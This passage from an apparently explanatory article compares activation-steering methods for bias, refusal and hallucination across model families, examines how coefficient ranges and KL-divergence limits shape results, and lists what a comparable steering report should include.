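LAT was the best method for bias at every size but almost useless for refusal, where its ratio never exceeded 0.30. DIM was the worst of the five for bias on the smallest model and second best on the largest. Results also varied widely between model families. ACE had the best ratio for hallucination on Qwen-2.5-7B, but its ratio on Gemma-2-2B was −0.96, meaning it made hallucination worse. A paper that tested only one model and one behaviour could therefore reasonably recommend almost any of these methods.

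A very small effect can also produce a high ratio. LAT's ratios for bias were above 7 on both Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B, even though LAT reduced bias only slightly.

The tuning may have favoured some methods. For methods that add a vector, Siu and colleagues tried whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3 on unit-length directions. Because residual norms differ so much between models, a coefficient of 3 can be a large change in one model and a tiny change in another. DIM and ACE had no coefficient to tune, so the limited range did not affect them.

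The results also depended on a limit on KL divergence. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting with a KL above 0.1 nats at the last token of ordinary requests. Without this limit, steering against refusal and hallucination was at least as effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. On Gemma-2-2B, every DIM setting for refusal exceeded the limit, and the researchers could not weaken the steering to meet it because the method had no adjustable strength.

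### What a comparable report needs

Readers could compare steering results much more easily if each paper gave the following information:

- The exact model, whether it has instruction tuning, and the prompt format.
- The steered layers and tokens, the length of the added vector, and the typical length of the residual stream at those layers.
- Every strength tried, how the researchers chose the final one, and whether they used separate prompts for the final score.
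- What counts as success, with results from generated text alongside any results from answer probabilities.
- The share of prompts that moved in the wrong direction, as well as the average effect.
- Separate measurements of fluency, relevance and capability, since a method can preserve one while damaging another.
- Results for the unsteered model, random directions at equal KL and a well-written prompt, all on the same test.
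- The trade-off curve, or at least the effect at several stated cost budgets. For a KL budget, this includes the direction of the divergence, the text and the number of tokens.

One objection to the last item is that no single budget suits every use. A company that steers a customer-service chatbot may accept almost no loss of accuracy. A researcher testing whether steering can reveal a model's hidden behaviour may tolerate badly damaged text. KL on encyclopaedia sentences may matter little to someone whose model only writes tool calls.

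The ranking of methods can change with the KL budget, which is a good reason not to compare them at one universal budget. In the example at the start of this section, suppose method B's effect stops growing once it reaches 2.5, while A's keeps following its formula. B is then better up to a KL of about 0.63 nats, and A is better beyond that. The chatbot company should choose B and the researcher might need A, but neither could tell this from a comparison at 0.2 nats alone.
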